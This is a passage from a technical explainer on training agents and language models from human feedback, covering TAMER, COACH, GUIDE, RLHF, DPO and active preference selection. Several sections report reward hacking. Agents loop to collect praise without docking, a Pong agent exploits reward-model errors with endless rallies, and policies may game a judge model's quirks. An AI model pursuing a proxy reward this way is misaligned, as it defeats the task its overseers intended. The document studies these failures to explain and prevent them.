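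The sample is probably biased in favor of active learning. The researchers wrote personally to 601 people who had published on it, and people who had given up on it had less reason to answer. The survey also measures opinions, and it predates the current generation of models. Only two of the 33 projects used a model with a billion parameters or more, and most used small models such as BERT, which Google released in 2018.

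Google's ad-safety work suggests that language models can change the role of active learning without making it unnecessary. A language model searched an enormous pool of ads for likely violations, which takes a lot of work when violations are rare, and experts labelled only the ads the model seemed to have trouble classifying. Even a model that needed no training labels would need some for testing. At least part of the test sample should be random, because a test of only difficult ads cannot measure how often the model misclassifies ordinary ones.

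## Scoring an agent's behaviour while it acts

Evaluative feedback is a person's score for what an agent has just done, often simply "good" or "bad".

### TAMER

The standard method for learning from such scores is TAMER ("Training an Agent Manually via Evaluative Reinforcement"), which Knox and Stone introduced in *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement* (2009). A person watches the agent on a screen and presses one key to approve and another to disapprove. The agent ignores any reward from its environment. It learns to predict the person's score and takes the action with the highest predicted score.

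In ordinary reinforcement learning, the agent has to work out which of many earlier actions led to a reward. Knox and Stone recognised that an attentive person has already worked this out when they score an action. Someone who sees a robot turn away from its charger can disapprove at once, without waiting for the battery to run out. Because the person's score already reflects the action's long-term effects, the agent only needs supervised learning to predict it.

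At every time step, the agent does the following:

1. It adds up the key presses since the last step. If there were none, it skips to step 4.
2. It divides the credit for the press among its recent actions.
3. It adjusts its model $\hat H(s,a)$, which predicts the person's score for action $a$ in state $s$.
4. It takes the action with the highest predicted score.

When the trainer gives no feedback, the agent leaves its predictions unchanged, because the trainer may be satisfied, distracted or gone. The agent also doesn't need to explore at random. If the trainer keeps disapproving of an action, that action's predicted score falls below another's, and the agent tries the other action instead.

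Step 2 is necessary because people take time to react. In Mountain Car, a standard test in which a car rocks between two hills until it has enough speed to climb one, the agent acts about every 0.15 seconds. Knox and Stone assumed that a person presses between 0.2 and 0.6 seconds after the action they are judging, with all delays in that range equally likely. The credit $c_i$ for an action is the probability that the person was judging that action.

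Suppose a person presses "good" just as an action ends. That action began only 0.15 seconds ago, so it gets no credit. The action before it ran from 0.30 to 0.15 seconds ago. Of that time, 0.1 seconds fall inside the 0.4-second window, so it gets a credit of 0.25. The two actions before that lie wholly inside the window and get 0.375 each. For a press with value $h$, the model then reduces the loss

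$$L = \tfrac{1}{2}\Big(h - \sum_i c_i\,\hat H(s_i,a_i)\Big)^2$$

If "good" counts as 1 and the model is a table of predictions that all start at 0, the error is 1. With a step size of 0.2, the update raises the three predictions by 0.05, 0.075 and 0.075. Some of this credit goes to the wrong actions, but an action that comes before praise by chance will not do so consistently.

In Knox and Stone's experiments with TAMER, human scores made learning faster at the start but did not lead to better final performance. Nine people trained agents to play Tetris and 19 trained Mountain Car agents. At least a quarter of each group could not program. After two practice runs, the Tetris trainers' agents cleared about 66 lines a game by their third game, while the best earlier method that Knox and Stone list for so short a training time cleared 5. Methods that searched directly for a good policy cleared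 hundreds of thousands of lines, but only after thousands of games. Most trainers stopped giving feedback by the end of the fifth game because they didn't think they could improve the agent. In Mountain Car, TAMER beat a well-tuned reinforcement learning agent for five attempts before the other agent caught up.

### Deep TAMER and Atari Bowling

TAMER's model in these experiments was linear, a weighted sum of features that the researchers had designed. This kind of model works badly on raw images, so *Deep TAMER* (Warnell, Waytowich and colleagues, 2017) replaced it with a deep neural network. Such a network would normally need far more scores than one person can give, and the researchers dealt with this problem in two ways.

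One part of the network, the encoder, was first trained without human input. It learned to compress two game images (51,200 pixels) into 100 numbers from which a second network could reconstruct them. The training images came from random play. The human scores then had to train only a small network that took those 100 numbers as input.

The agent also stored every score, along with the actions it might refer to, in a feedback replay buffer. It trained on each new score immediately and on a sample of stored scores every ten time steps. People gave a score about every 25 steps, so most of the training reused old scores.

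The test was the Atari game Bowling, in which the player positions the bowler, releases the ball and can make it curve once. Nine trainers each played two games, practised giving feedback for 10 minutes and then trained a new agent for 15 minutes. Trainers tended to wait for the pins to fall before judging a throw, so the researchers widened the delay window to about 4 seconds, which worked better than a distribution that favoured shorter delays.

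On average, the agents overtook their trainers' scores after 7 minutes and a professional game tester's after 15. Six of the nine trainers produced an agent that played better than they did. Two standard deep reinforcement learning methods learned nothing useful in the same 15 minutes. Even after days of training, several such methods of the time had scored only 35 to 70 out of a possible 270. The original TAMER, which had its own nine trainers, also failed.

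At about 20 steps a second, 15 minutes is roughly 18,000 environment steps, compared with 50 to 100 million for the deep reinforcement learning agents. This count excludes the random play used to train the encoder, though that play took no human time. The human feedback amounted to about 1,000 scores. Bowling, the only game Warnell and colleagues tested, suits the method unusually well because a person can see within seconds whether a throw was good.

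### Praise depends on what the agent usually does

TAMER assumes that a person has a fixed score in mind for each action in each state. *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues, 2017) tested this by asking people online to train a virtual dog to reach a goal quickly without crossing certain squares. In the first two rounds, some people saw a bad dog that walked straight across the forbidden squares, others an alright dog that took a long detour, and others a good dog that took the shortest permitted route. In the last round, every dog took the detour.

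People scored the first step of that detour on a scale from −50 to 50. The average was +9.8 if the dog had been bad, −18.3 if it had been alright and −10.8 if it had been good. On average, people therefore praised the step if they saw it as an improvement and criticised it otherwise.

MacGlashan and colleagues proposed that such feedback resembles the advantage function, which measures how much better an action is than what the policy $\pi$ usually does:

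$$A^\pi(s,a) = Q^\pi(s,a) - V^\pi(s)$$

Here $Q^\pi(s,a)$ is the total reward the agent can expect if it takes action $a$ now and follows its policy afterwards, and $V^\pi(s)$ is the value of the state under that policy. Suppose three actions are worth 1, 2 and 3. The action worth 2 has an advantage of about +1 when the agent nearly always takes the worst action, but about −1 once it has learned to take the best one. The advantage of the best action shrinks towards zero as the agent adopts it, which fits the observation that trainers praise less as an agent improves.

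Their algorithm, COACH (Convergent Actor-Critic by Humans), uses the score directly to change the policy. In an actor-critic method, one part of the program (the actor) chooses actions and another (the critic) estimates how much better or worse than expected each one turned out. COACH puts the person in the critic's place. After a score $f$ for action $a$ in state $s$, it changes the policy's parameters $\theta$ by

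$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \alpha\, f\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a \mid s)$$

where $\alpha$ is the step size. The gradient points in the direction that makes the action more likely, so praise makes the agent repeat it more often and criticism less often.

TAMER and COACH behave differently when praise tapers off. Suppose that, after a burst of key presses, a TAMER agent predicts a score of 3 for staying still and 2 for moving forward. It stays still, and the trainer, now satisfied, presses "good" only once. The model lowers its prediction for staying still towards 1. After enough single presses, the prediction falls below 2 and the agent moves forward, although it has received only praise for staying still. MacGlashan and colleagues produced this failure on a real robot. In COACH, any praise for staying still makes the agent more likely to do it again.

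With COACH, the robot learned five behaviours, such as following a ball, in under two minutes each. With TAMER, it learned the three simpler ones but failed at the two that combined skills. The trainer was one of the paper's authors and used strategies that COACH was designed to exploit, so the trials do not show how well other people would train the robot.

The advantage is also only a rough model of human feedback. When a dog takes its usual detour, the advantage is zero, yet people who had watched the alright dog scored that step at −18.3. They may have been criticising the lack of progress. *Convergence of a Human-in-the-Loop Policy-Gradient Algorithm With Eligibility Trace* (2021) proves that a version of COACH converges if the feedback exactly equals the advantage, a condition that real trainers don't meet.

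### Praise loops

Ordinary reinforcement learning could instead maximise the sum of the scores and the environment's reward. This can teach an agent to repeat a loop of actions that earns positive scores.

Suppose a robot is either far from its charger or near it. From "near" it can dock, which earns 10 from the environment and ends the attempt, or it can step back to "far". A person adds 1 for stepping closer or docking and subtracts 0.5 for stepping away. Each score is a sensible comment on a single move, but stepping away and back again earns a net 0.5, and the robot can do it forever. If each step of delay multiplies a reward by 0.99, docking from "near" is worth 11, while going back and forth forever is worth

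$$\frac{-0.5 + 0.99 \times 1}{1 - 0.99^2} \approx 24.6$$

A robot that maximises its total reward will therefore never dock, but one that considers only the next reward will dock at once, because 11 is more than −0.5. TAMER avoids this problem because it always takes the action with the best immediate score.

In *Teaching with Rewards and Punishments*, Ho, Littman and colleagues (2015) asked 39 people to train virtual dogs to follow a path to a house without entering the garden. Of these, 36 gave scores that would reward a dog for walking up the path, cutting back through the garden and starting again. When another 37 people each trained one dog over eight simulated days, 24 still rewarded the loop on the last day. Most participants thought a dog would prefer two scoldings followed by four praises to nothing. They seem to have meant their scores as comments on each move, without considering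 the total a dog could collect.

Knox and Stone (2014), in *Framing Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward*, used models of 19 people's scores from the Mountain Car experiment to train new agents to maximise the predicted scores over time. When later scores counted as much as immediate ones, all 19 agents performed as badly as the test allowed. With a discount factor of 0.99 per step, 18 did. These failing agents collected more predicted praise than agents that reached the goal. People had scored the original agents under TAMER and might have scored the new ones differently, but a live experiment in a small maze found the same pattern.

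An agent that considers only the next score avoids loops, but the person has to teach it every move. An agent that looks further ahead could learn where the goal is and find its own way if something blocked the usual route. Knox and Stone got this to work in the maze by sending the agent back to the start after it reached the goal and treating the task as ongoing, so that reaching the goal no longer cut off future praise. The fix worked less well when the agent could not fully recalculate its plan after each score, as is normal in a large task.

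The standard remedy is potential-based shaping, the method from the corridor example. With the discount for delay included, the extra reward is

$$F(s,s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

where $\Phi(s)$ is the potential of state $s$ and $\gamma$ is the discount per step. Let the potential be 1 for "near" and 0 for "far" and for the docked robot. Stepping closer now earns 0.99, and stepping away or docking costs 1. Docking from "near" is worth 10 − 1 = 9. Going back and forth forever is worth

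$$\frac{-1 + 0.99 \times 0.99}{1 - 0.99^2} = -1$$

Docking is 10 better than looping, as it would be without shaping. The extra rewards add up to −1 whatever route the robot takes from "near", so they cannot change which policy is best.

To use human feedback this way, a designer could ask people to rate situations instead of moves and reward the agent for the change in rating. This works only if the environment's own reward describes the task correctly. If human ratings are the only source of reward, shaping makes every policy equally good, including those that never dock.

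### GUIDE

In *GUIDE*, Zhang, Ji and colleagues (2024) added live scores directly to the environment's reward. They tested the method on 50 people with no prior training in the tasks or the algorithm. Earlier studies had mostly used fewer than ten people, often including the designers. Each trainer gave a continuous score by moving a mouse over a window, and the system shifted the scores back by one or two seconds to allow for reaction time. Meanwhile, a second network learned to predict the scores. After 10 minutes the trainer stopped, and this network supplied the scores for another 10 minutes.

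The three tasks were a version of Bowling, a search for treasure in a maze, and a maze chase against another player. In Bowling, all the methods did about equally well. In the mazes, GUIDE's success rates were up to 30 percent higher than those of the same reinforcement learning algorithm without human scores, and it reached that algorithm's performance in half the training time. Averaged over all 50 trainers, GUIDE also beat an improved Deep TAMER by up to 40 percentage points. Deep TAMER did not use the environment's reward, so this comparison favours GUIDE and does not show how much of the gain came from continuous scores rather than from having a second source of reward.

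The task design may have helped GUIDE avoid praise loops. The agent lost 1 point per step in the mazes, and GUIDE's scores range from −1 to 1. If the system adds these scores to the task reward without rescaling them, even constant praise only cancels the penalty, so wandering can never earn a positive total. A task without a step penalty would be a harder test of whether GUIDE avoids praise loops.

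Trainers who did better on tests of skills such as mental rotation tended to train better agents. Zhang and colleagues also tried a reward written by experts and treated it as an upper limit on GUIDE's performance. Live scoring adds little where experts can write such a reward.

### Hints about direction

In the robot navigation task in *CueLearner*, each hint about a proposed direction of travel is "already optimal", "more clockwise" or "more counterclockwise". A network learns to predict these hints and applies its predictions repeatedly, nudging the direction until the changes become small. The reinforcement learning agent uses the nudged directions in every second attempt, and the hints stop after a set number of attempts.

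The hints affect only which actions the agent tries. Its reward still comes entirely from the environment, so a bad hint can waste time but can't lead the agent to repeat the same actions just to collect praise.

In a simulated billiards game, 500 to 1,000 hints reduced the environment steps needed by about a third, and matching that speed-up with good-or-bad scores took five times as many labels. In navigation, 350 to 500 hints were enough, while scores took almost ten times as many. These ratios come from simulated teachers that knew a good action for every situation. In a separate test, the researchers themselves gave 500 hints in under 40 minutes, and the resulting policy steered a real four-legged robot through obstacle courses with only minor scrapes.

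Hints worked less well for large changes. When the researchers moved a trained navigation policy to a very different building, the refined policy succeeded in 61 to 65 percent of attempts, compared with 68 percent without refinement.

### Why live scoring suits short tasks

Live scoring is most useful when people can recognise good behaviour quickly but would struggle to write a reward function for it. MacGlashan and colleagues mention earlier work that used it to train the controller of a prosthetic arm and an agent in an online chat room. Researchers still study live scoring, but mostly on short tasks. In GUIDE's treasure maze, for example, an attempt lasts at most 15 seconds.

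The time a person must spend scoring is one obstacle to longer tasks. Watching 50 million environment steps at Deep TAMER's speed would take one person about 29 days without a break, and a score every 25 steps would mean two million key presses. The scores would also become less reliable as the trainer tired. A model that predicts the scores can take over the scoring, as in GUIDE, but it has learned only from behaviour the person saw. As the agent improves, it reaches situations the person never judged.

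Live scoring also requires the trainer to judge an action within seconds. If a mistake causes no visible trouble for ten minutes, the trainer may approve of it at the time, and a later "bad" will lower the score of whatever the agent has just done. Knox and Stone left this problem to future work in 2009. *Pref-GUIDE* (2025), a successor to GUIDE, learns from preferences. When people compare recordings of two attempts, they can watch each one to the end before judging it.

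## Comparing two outputs or behaviours

In a preference comparison, a person chooses the better of two outputs or behaviours, such as two chatbot answers or two short videos of a robot. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) gets its training signal from these choices.

People rarely keep to a steady scale when they give scores. In MacGlashan and colleagues' experiment, people's scores for the same step depended on how the virtual dog they had seen earlier behaved. If a trainer becomes stricter over an afternoon, the scores fall even if the agent's behaviour has not changed. In a comparison, the extra strictness applies to both options, so the choice should stay the same.

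Comparisons also help when single actions are hard to judge. The 2019 survey *Leveraging Human Guidance for Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks* mentions simulated robots that have many joints and bodies unlike a person's. People would struggle to judge a single twist of a joint, but they can fairly easily say which of two robots moved better.

The evidence that comparing is easier than scoring is mostly practical experience. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) write in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* that people found it much easier to give consistent comparisons than consistent scores, especially for simulated robots, but they did not run an experiment to measure the difference.

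A choice between two outputs does not record how much better the winner was. Ranking several outputs at once recovers some of that information, since a ranking of four outputs contains six comparisons.

### From choices to scores

Reinforcement learning needs a number, so the learner has to turn choices into scores. The standard way is the Bradley-Terry model, which two statisticians published in 1952. It gives each option a hidden score $r$ and assumes that a person prefers A to B with probability

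$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{e^{r_A}}{e^{r_A} + e^{r_B}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

If the scores are equal, the person is equally likely to choose either. A gap of 1 predicts that the person will choose the higher-scoring option 73 percent of the time, a gap of 2 predicts 88 percent, and a gap of 4 predicts 98 percent. Only the gap matters, so scores of 5 and 4 predict the same choices as scores of 1 and 0. Similarly, the difference between two chess players' ratings predicts how often one will beat the other.

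A reward model is usually a neural network that outputs $r$. Training adjusts it to reduce the loss

$$L = -\log P(\text{chosen} \succ \text{rejected})$$

Suppose the network scores A one point above B. If the person chooses A, the loss is 0.31, and if they choose B, it is 1.31. With a gap of 4, the two losses are 0.02 and 4.02. Training corrects the gap in proportion to the probability the network gave to the option the person rejected. A confident prediction therefore leads to almost no correction when the person agrees with it and a large one when they disagree, even if the person is mistaken.

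The gap between two outputs' scores depends on how often people disagree about which is better. If 73 of 100 people prefer A, the loss is lowest when A's score is about 1 higher than B's. If all 100 prefer A, widening the gap always lowers the loss, so the gap would grow forever without some limit on the network. Most pairs get only one label, so the network has to estimate the gap by generalising from similar pairs.

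The model gives each option a single score, so it cannot represent someone who prefers A to B, B to C and C to A.

### Backflips and Atari games

Christiano and colleagues, at OpenAI and DeepMind, were not the first to train agents from preferences, but they were the first to make the approach practical for deep reinforcement learning. Their system runs three processes at the same time:

1. The agent acts, and a standard reinforcement learning algorithm trains its policy to maximise the reward model's predictions.
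2. The system picks pairs of clips from the agent's behaviour, each one to two seconds long, and shows them to a person. The person picks one, calls it a tie or answers "can't tell".
3. The reward model trains on the comparisons collected so far.

The model scores a clip by adding up the rewards it predicts for each step, so it learns rewards for single steps from a person's judgements of whole clips. The system counts a tie as half a choice for each clip and discards pairs marked "can't tell". The agent keeps training while the person watches the next pair.

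The reward model is an average of three networks, each trained on a different random resample of the comparisons. To allow for careless answers, the researchers assumed that people choose at random 10 percent of the time. If one option scores 4 points higher than the other, the predicted chance that a person will choose it is then 93 percent instead of 98. That chance can't exceed 95 percent however large the gap in scores, which limits the damage from a single wrong answer.

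The team also ran the system with a simulated teacher, which always chose the clip with the higher true reward. The agent never saw that reward.

| Task | Human comparisons | Who made them | Simulated comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eight simulated-robot tasks | 700 per task | Contractors, and an author for two tasks | 350, 700 or 1,400 |
| Seven Atari games | 5,500 per game | Contractors | Several amounts, including 3,300 |
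| Backflip by a one-legged robot | 900 | The authors | None |
| Running on one leg | 800 | The authors | None |
| Keeping level with other cars in a racing game | About 1,300 | The authors | None |

On the robot tasks, 700 comparisons were enough to nearly match ordinary reinforcement learning with the true reward. Human comparisons ranged from half as efficient as simulated ones to equally efficient, except on one task, where they did better. On that task, the contractors had been told to prefer a four-legged robot that was standing upright, which turned out to be a useful intermediate goal.

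Atari games were harder. Agents trained on human comparisons often did about as well as agents trained on 40 percent fewer simulated comparisons. The agent playing Qbert never got past the first level, perhaps because short clips of that game are confusing. In Enduro, a racing game, people favoured any progress towards passing a car, and the agent did better than the same algorithm trained on the game's own score. These results are uncertain because each task had only one run with human comparisons.

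The backflip is a better example of the method's purpose, because it had no existing reward function and writing one would have been difficult. With 900 comparisons, made in under an hour, the robot learned to flip, land upright and repeat. Without a reward function, there was also no score to check the result against, so the evidence is a video.

Most of the saving in human time comes from the reward model. An Atari agent trained for 50 million steps, but the 5,500 pairs of 25-step clips that people compared covered at most 275,000 of them, or about half of 1 percent. The reward model scored the rest. Labelling took about five hours, far less than watching every step. Christiano and colleagues estimated that this labour cost about $36 at the US minimum wage and the computing about $25, so cutting the number of labels further would not have saved much money.

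They then removed parts of the system one at a time, using only simulated comparisons. The system normally generated ten times as many pairs as it needed and asked about the ones its three networks disagreed on most. This form of query by committee did worse on some tasks than choosing pairs at random. The researchers call their measure a crude approximation, and it relied on only three networks.

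Collecting all the comparisons at the start did much more harm. As the agent improved, it reached situations that the reward model had not been trained on, and it learned to exploit the model's errors. In Pong, one such agent learned to avoid losing points but not to win them, and played extremely long rallies that repeated the same moves. This is strong evidence for keeping people in the loop throughout training.

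The researchers also replaced the comparisons with the exact total reward for each clip. On the robot tasks, comparisons worked much better, probably because the rewards varied so much in size that they were hard to predict. Comparisons can therefore help even when the scores contain no human error. On Atari, neither method was consistently better. Comparing clips worked better than comparing single frames, which would have needed many more comparisons to reach the same result. Longer clips gave the model more information per comparison but less per frame, and they took longer to watch.

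### The RLHF pipeline for language models

A language model's policy is the rule by which it produces a response to a prompt. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, describe how OpenAI used a team of 40 contractors to turn GPT-3, a model trained to predict text, into InstructGPT, which follows instructions. The process had three steps:

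1. Contractors wrote good responses to prompts, and GPT-3 learned to imitate them. This supervised step used about 13,000 prompts.
2. Contractors ranked several model responses to each prompt, and a reward model learned to predict their preferences. This step used about 33,000 prompts.
3. The model from step 1 wrote responses to about 31,000 prompts, the reward model scored them, and reinforcement learning made high-scoring responses more likely. This step needed no human labels.

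Contractors preferred the largest InstructGPT model's responses to those of the same-sized GPT-3 85 percent of the time. They even preferred a version of InstructGPT with 1.3 billion parameters to GPT-3 with 175 billion. Contractors who had supplied no training data preferred InstructGPT about as often as those who had.

Steps 2 and 3 can be repeated, with people ranking responses from the latest policy. In practice, most of InstructGPT's comparison data came from the supervised models, and only some came from models already trained by reinforcement learning. People were therefore usually judging a model that their rankings had not yet changed.

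Step 3 usually includes a penalty for moving too far from the supervised model, which is called the reference. For a prompt $x$ and response $y$, training maximises

$$\mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\big)$$

where KL, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how far the policy's probabilities have moved from the reference's, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. Without the penalty, the policy may drift towards strange responses that the reward model overrates. The policy that maximises this expression multiplies the reference's probability for each response by $e^{r/\beta}$ and rescales the results to add up to 1. If the reference gives two responses 50 percent each and their rewards differ by 1, the better response gets 73 percent when $\beta$ is 1 and 98 percent when $\beta$ is 0.25.

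Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023, uses this relationship to avoid training a separate reward model. As Li and Yan (2025) explain in *Towards Efficient Online Exploration for Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback*, the relationship also works backwards, so the policy's own probabilities imply a reward gap:

$$r_A - r_B = \beta\left(\log\frac{\pi(A)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(A)} - \log\frac{\pi(B)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(B)}\right)$$

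In the example with $\beta$ at 0.25, changing the probabilities of the two responses from 50 percent each to 98 and 2 percent implies a gap of about 1. DPO puts this gap into the Bradley-Terry loss and trains the policy directly on the comparisons, as in supervised learning. It is simpler than the full pipeline, but it learns only from pairs that someone has compared, while a separate reward model can also score new responses.

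### Matching 200,000 comparisons with fewer than 20,000

A Google DeepMind team, Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, tested how much a tighter loop could reduce the number of comparisons. They started with a supervised version of Gemma, a language model with 9 billion parameters, and used 200,000 training prompts, with one comparison per prompt. They tried four versions of RLHF:

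- Offline RLHF collects every comparison from the starting model, fits a reward model and then trains the policy.
- Periodic RLHF stops after every 25,600 comparisons and trains a new reward model and policy on all the data so far. The new policy writes the next responses for comparison.
- Online RLHF makes a small update to both the reward model and the policy after every 64 comparisons.
- Information-directed exploration is online RLHF with a rule for choosing which two responses to compare.

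Models trained with online RLHF tend to improve for a while and then collapse. Stopping early or learning more slowly avoids the collapse, but the final model is worse. One team found a better solution, which it calls an affirmative nudge. Normally, the policy update for each response in a pair depends on the reward model's predicted probability that it beats the other, minus 0.5. If response A has a 70 percent chance of beating B, A gets a signal of +0.2 and B gets −0.2. The nudge adds a small positive constant to both. A constant of 0.05 would change the signals to +0.25 and −0.15.

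This small change prevented the collapse without a lower learning rate. The paper does not explain why. One possible reason is that making a response less likely does not control which other responses become more likely, so it may help if the updates that raise a response's probability outweigh those that lower it.

Choosing a pair requires an estimate of the reward model's uncertainty. The team added 100 small networks, called heads, on top of the main network. Each head combines a fixed random part with a part that is trained on the comparisons. The random parts make the heads differ at first, and training brings their predictions together where there is enough data. The heads add less than 5 percent to the number of parameters.

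The policy generates 16 responses to each prompt, which make 120 possible pairs. Each of the 100 heads predicts the probability that one response in a pair will be preferred to the other, and the system collects feedback on the pair for which these predictions vary most.

In one of the paper's prompts, the task is to classify a comment about water in food as negative or positive. The pair with the least variation was "Positive." and "Positive sentiment." These mean the same thing, so a person might choose either, and their choice would mostly be noise. Uncertainty sampling could still pick this pair, just as it could pick the smudged digit in the BALD example.

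The pair with the most variation was "positive" and "Neutral." These differ in meaning, and the heads gave different predictions of which would win, so either answer would contradict some of those predictions.

Information-directed exploration matched offline RLHF trained on 200,000 comparisons while using fewer than 20,000, a more than tenfold reduction. Asghari and colleagues put the reduction in earlier work at two to five times. The more than tenfold reduction comes from the whole method, including the frequent updates and the nudge, so choosing better pairs accounts for only part of it.

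A reward model, rather than people, made the choices in these comparisons. It was based on Gemini 1.5 Pro, a much larger language model, and had been trained on real human feedback. The same reward model also judged the final win rates, so a policy that had learned to exploit its quirks would have scored well. The reward model's choices included random noise, but the noise followed the Bradley-Terry formula exactly, so it matched the learner's assumptions better than real people's mistakes would.

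Using people would also be slower. Collecting 20,000 comparisons in batches of 64 takes about 313 rounds, and the learner has to wait for the answers in each one. Christiano and colleagues' system avoided such waits by training the agent while people labelled.

The paper also projects that one million comparisons would do the work of one billion, a 1,000-fold saving. This is an extrapolation. The team fitted a curve to each method's win rate $w$ after $n$ comparisons:

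$$w(n) = 1 - \tfrac{1}{2}\left(\frac{n}{a}\right)^{-b}$$

One billion comparisons is 5,000 times as many as the offline method received in the experiment, and a small error in $b$ greatly changes an extrapolation that long. Halving the share of losses takes $2^{1/b}$ times as many comparisons, which is 1,024 times as many if $b$ is 0.10 but only about 320 times if $b$ is 0.12. The 1,000-fold saving is therefore a guess about how the curves continue, whereas the tenfold saving was measured, though with a simulated teacher.

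### Which pairs are worth comparing

Other experiments on choosing pairs have had mixed results. *Random Is Hard to Beat* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested active selection with online DPO on models of up to 7 billion parameters. The method picked the prompts for which the model's responses were most uncertain, and then the pairs with the largest implied reward gap. It had no consistent advantage over choosing pairs at random, and each cycle of choosing pairs and updating the model took about 20 times as long.

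Selecting pairs did help one fragile model, Gemma-2B, when it was trained to be harmless. Its accuracy on general benchmarks hardly changed with selected pairs, whereas with random pairs some runs collapsed and accuracy fell by about 10 points on average. However, win rates did not meaningfully improve.

In *ActiveUltraFeedback*, Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues (2026) found much larger gains. For each prompt, they collected responses from 30 language models and tried several rules for choosing which two to compare. They used the resulting comparisons to fine-tune an 8-billion-parameter model with DPO and to train a separate reward model. The table gives the improvement over the starting model on benchmarks scored from 0 to 1.

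| Rule for choosing the pair | Model fine-tuned with DPO | Reward model |
|---|---|---|
| Random | +0.046 | +0.278 |
| Most uncertain outcome | +0.016 | +0.297 |
| Large predicted gap, using random estimates | +0.127 | +0.312 |
| Large predicted gap, using optimistic estimates | +0.120 | +0.339 |
| A large model's response against a small model's, with no labels | +0.137 | +0.100 |

DPO worked better with 5,000 to 10,000 pairs with large predicted gaps than with 60,000 random pairs. It did worse with the most uncertain pairs than with random ones. Reward models did slightly better with the most uncertain pairs, but the difference was within the range the team attributes to chance. Selecting pairs also saved less data for reward models, which needed about 40,000 selected pairs to match the results from the full dataset.

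The method in the last row uses no judge and always treats the large model's response as better. It produced the best DPO result, although mainly because of one benchmark, and by far the worst reward model. For DPO on common tasks, a reliable gap in quality may therefore matter more than a judge's opinion of each pair. The judge in the other rows was a language model, so the study does not measure how many human comparisons the rules would save.

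These results can be reconciled with Asghari and colleagues' success in asking about uncertain pairs. In DPO, the compared pair is also the training example, so two responses of similar quality teach the policy little about what a good response looks like. Asghari and colleagues use the answers to improve a reward model, then train the policy partly on other pairs, including the responses with the highest and lowest predicted rewards. It may be best to learn what people prefer from uncertain pairs, then train the policy on pairs with a large gap in quality. The team also tried online methods without a reward model and found them uncompetitive.

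That doesn't explain why Oh and colleagues gained so little from large gaps. The reason may be that they chose from several responses by a single model, which probably differ less in quality than responses from 30 models. They also tested only one selection method.

Zhao and Jun (2026), in *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning*, argue that many methods borrow selection criteria from classical statistics that do not suit preferences. They prove what they call the first guarantee for active preference learning that ties the number of labels to the particular problem. Their methods also needed less data than existing ones on real and synthetic preferences.

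### What regret bounds promise

Theorists usually measure online RLHF by its regret, which is the total amount by which the policy falls short of the best possible policy over all rounds. If a policy always falls short by 0.5, its regret is 50 after 100 rounds and 5,000 after 10,000. If regret instead grows with the square root of the number of rounds, it might be 10 after 100 rounds and 100 after 10,000, so the average shortfall drops from 0.1 to 0.01. A regret bound is a proven limit on how fast this total can grow. If the total grows more slowly than the number of rounds, the average shortfall goes to zero.

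Li and Yan show that some earlier methods can fail badly by this measure. Their example has three possible responses, one worth 1 and two worth 0. An earlier algorithm rates responses optimistically when their comparison with a fixed benchmark is uncertain, and here the benchmark favours the good response. If the first comparison is between the two bad responses, both still have an uncertain gap to the good one, so the algorithm keeps sampling them and comparing them with each other. Those comparisons provide no information about how either compares with the good response.

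There is at least a 16 percent chance that this continues for a number of rounds that grows exponentially with the ratio of the reward range to the strength of the KL penalty. If that ratio is 20, the algorithm can be stuck for over 240 million rounds. Always comparing against a fixed reference policy does not solve the problem either, because if the reference is poor, the new response nearly always wins and the answers provide little information.

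They solve this by comparing a response from the current policy with one from the previous policy, and by measuring uncertainty against a benchmark that improves during training. They prove that regret then grows at most in proportion to $T^{(\beta+1)/(\beta+2)}$ over $T$ rounds, where $\beta$ is again the strength of the penalty. This is close to the square root of $T$ when the penalty is weak. The bound also depends on the number of responses and the range of rewards, but no longer exponentially.

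The proof covers a fixed list of responses with no prompts, and it assumes that people choose according to the Bradley-Terry model. The bound grows with the length of the list, and a language model can produce more responses than anyone could list. The result gives developers a reason to prefer one way of choosing comparisons over another, but it does not estimate how many comparisons they need.

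In practice, the gains from such methods have been smaller than the theory might suggest. *Data-dependent Exploration for Online Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Zhang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) adds a bonus for exploring responses unlike those already compared. After three rounds of training, the resulting model had a win rate of 74.1 percent, against 72.5 percent for plain online DPO. A reward model supplied the labels here too.

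### Whether RLHF benefits from more data

Asghari and colleagues contrast their results with *Does RLHF Scale?* (Hou, Du and colleagues, 2024), which they cite as finding that RLHF improves very little even with much more preference data. This doesn't quite describe the experiment, in which Hou and colleagues kept the reward model fixed and trained the policy on more than 200,000 prompts, a step that uses no new human judgements. Performance on mathematics and programming rose quickly and then levelled off, while the predicted reward kept rising. *Exploring Data Scaling Trends and Effects in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) reports that increasing the share of newly collected training data lowered performance, and attributes this to a shortage of good prompts.

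The reward model improved when Hou and colleagues gave it more data. They used 11,000 mathematics questions with up to 40 solutions each, and adding new questions helped more than adding solutions to the same ones. The labels recorded whether a solution was correct, not which of two responses a person preferred, so this is only indirect evidence about human comparisons.

The two papers are therefore compatible. With a fixed reward model, extra prompts only train the policy harder against that model's errors. New comparisons of the policy's latest responses can correct some of those errors. Hou and colleagues recommend collecting as much varied data as possible for the reward model, but only a moderate number of good prompts for the policy.

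## Demonstrating a task and correcting the learner's actions

People who can do a task can show a learner what to do instead of judging what it does. The simplest way to use their demonstrations is behaviour cloning, which treats each recorded situation as an input and the person's action as its label. Supervised learning then trains a policy to predict the action from the situation. The learner needs no reward and does not have to explore.

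The policy's actions affect which situations it encounters next, so one mistake can lead to another. Researchers call this compounding error. Suppose a person demonstrates driving by keeping to the middle of a lane. The cloned policy steers slightly wrong, and the car drifts towards the verge. None of the demonstrations show a car near the verge, so the policy is more likely to make another mistake there, which takes the car even further from anything in the data.

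### How the cost grows

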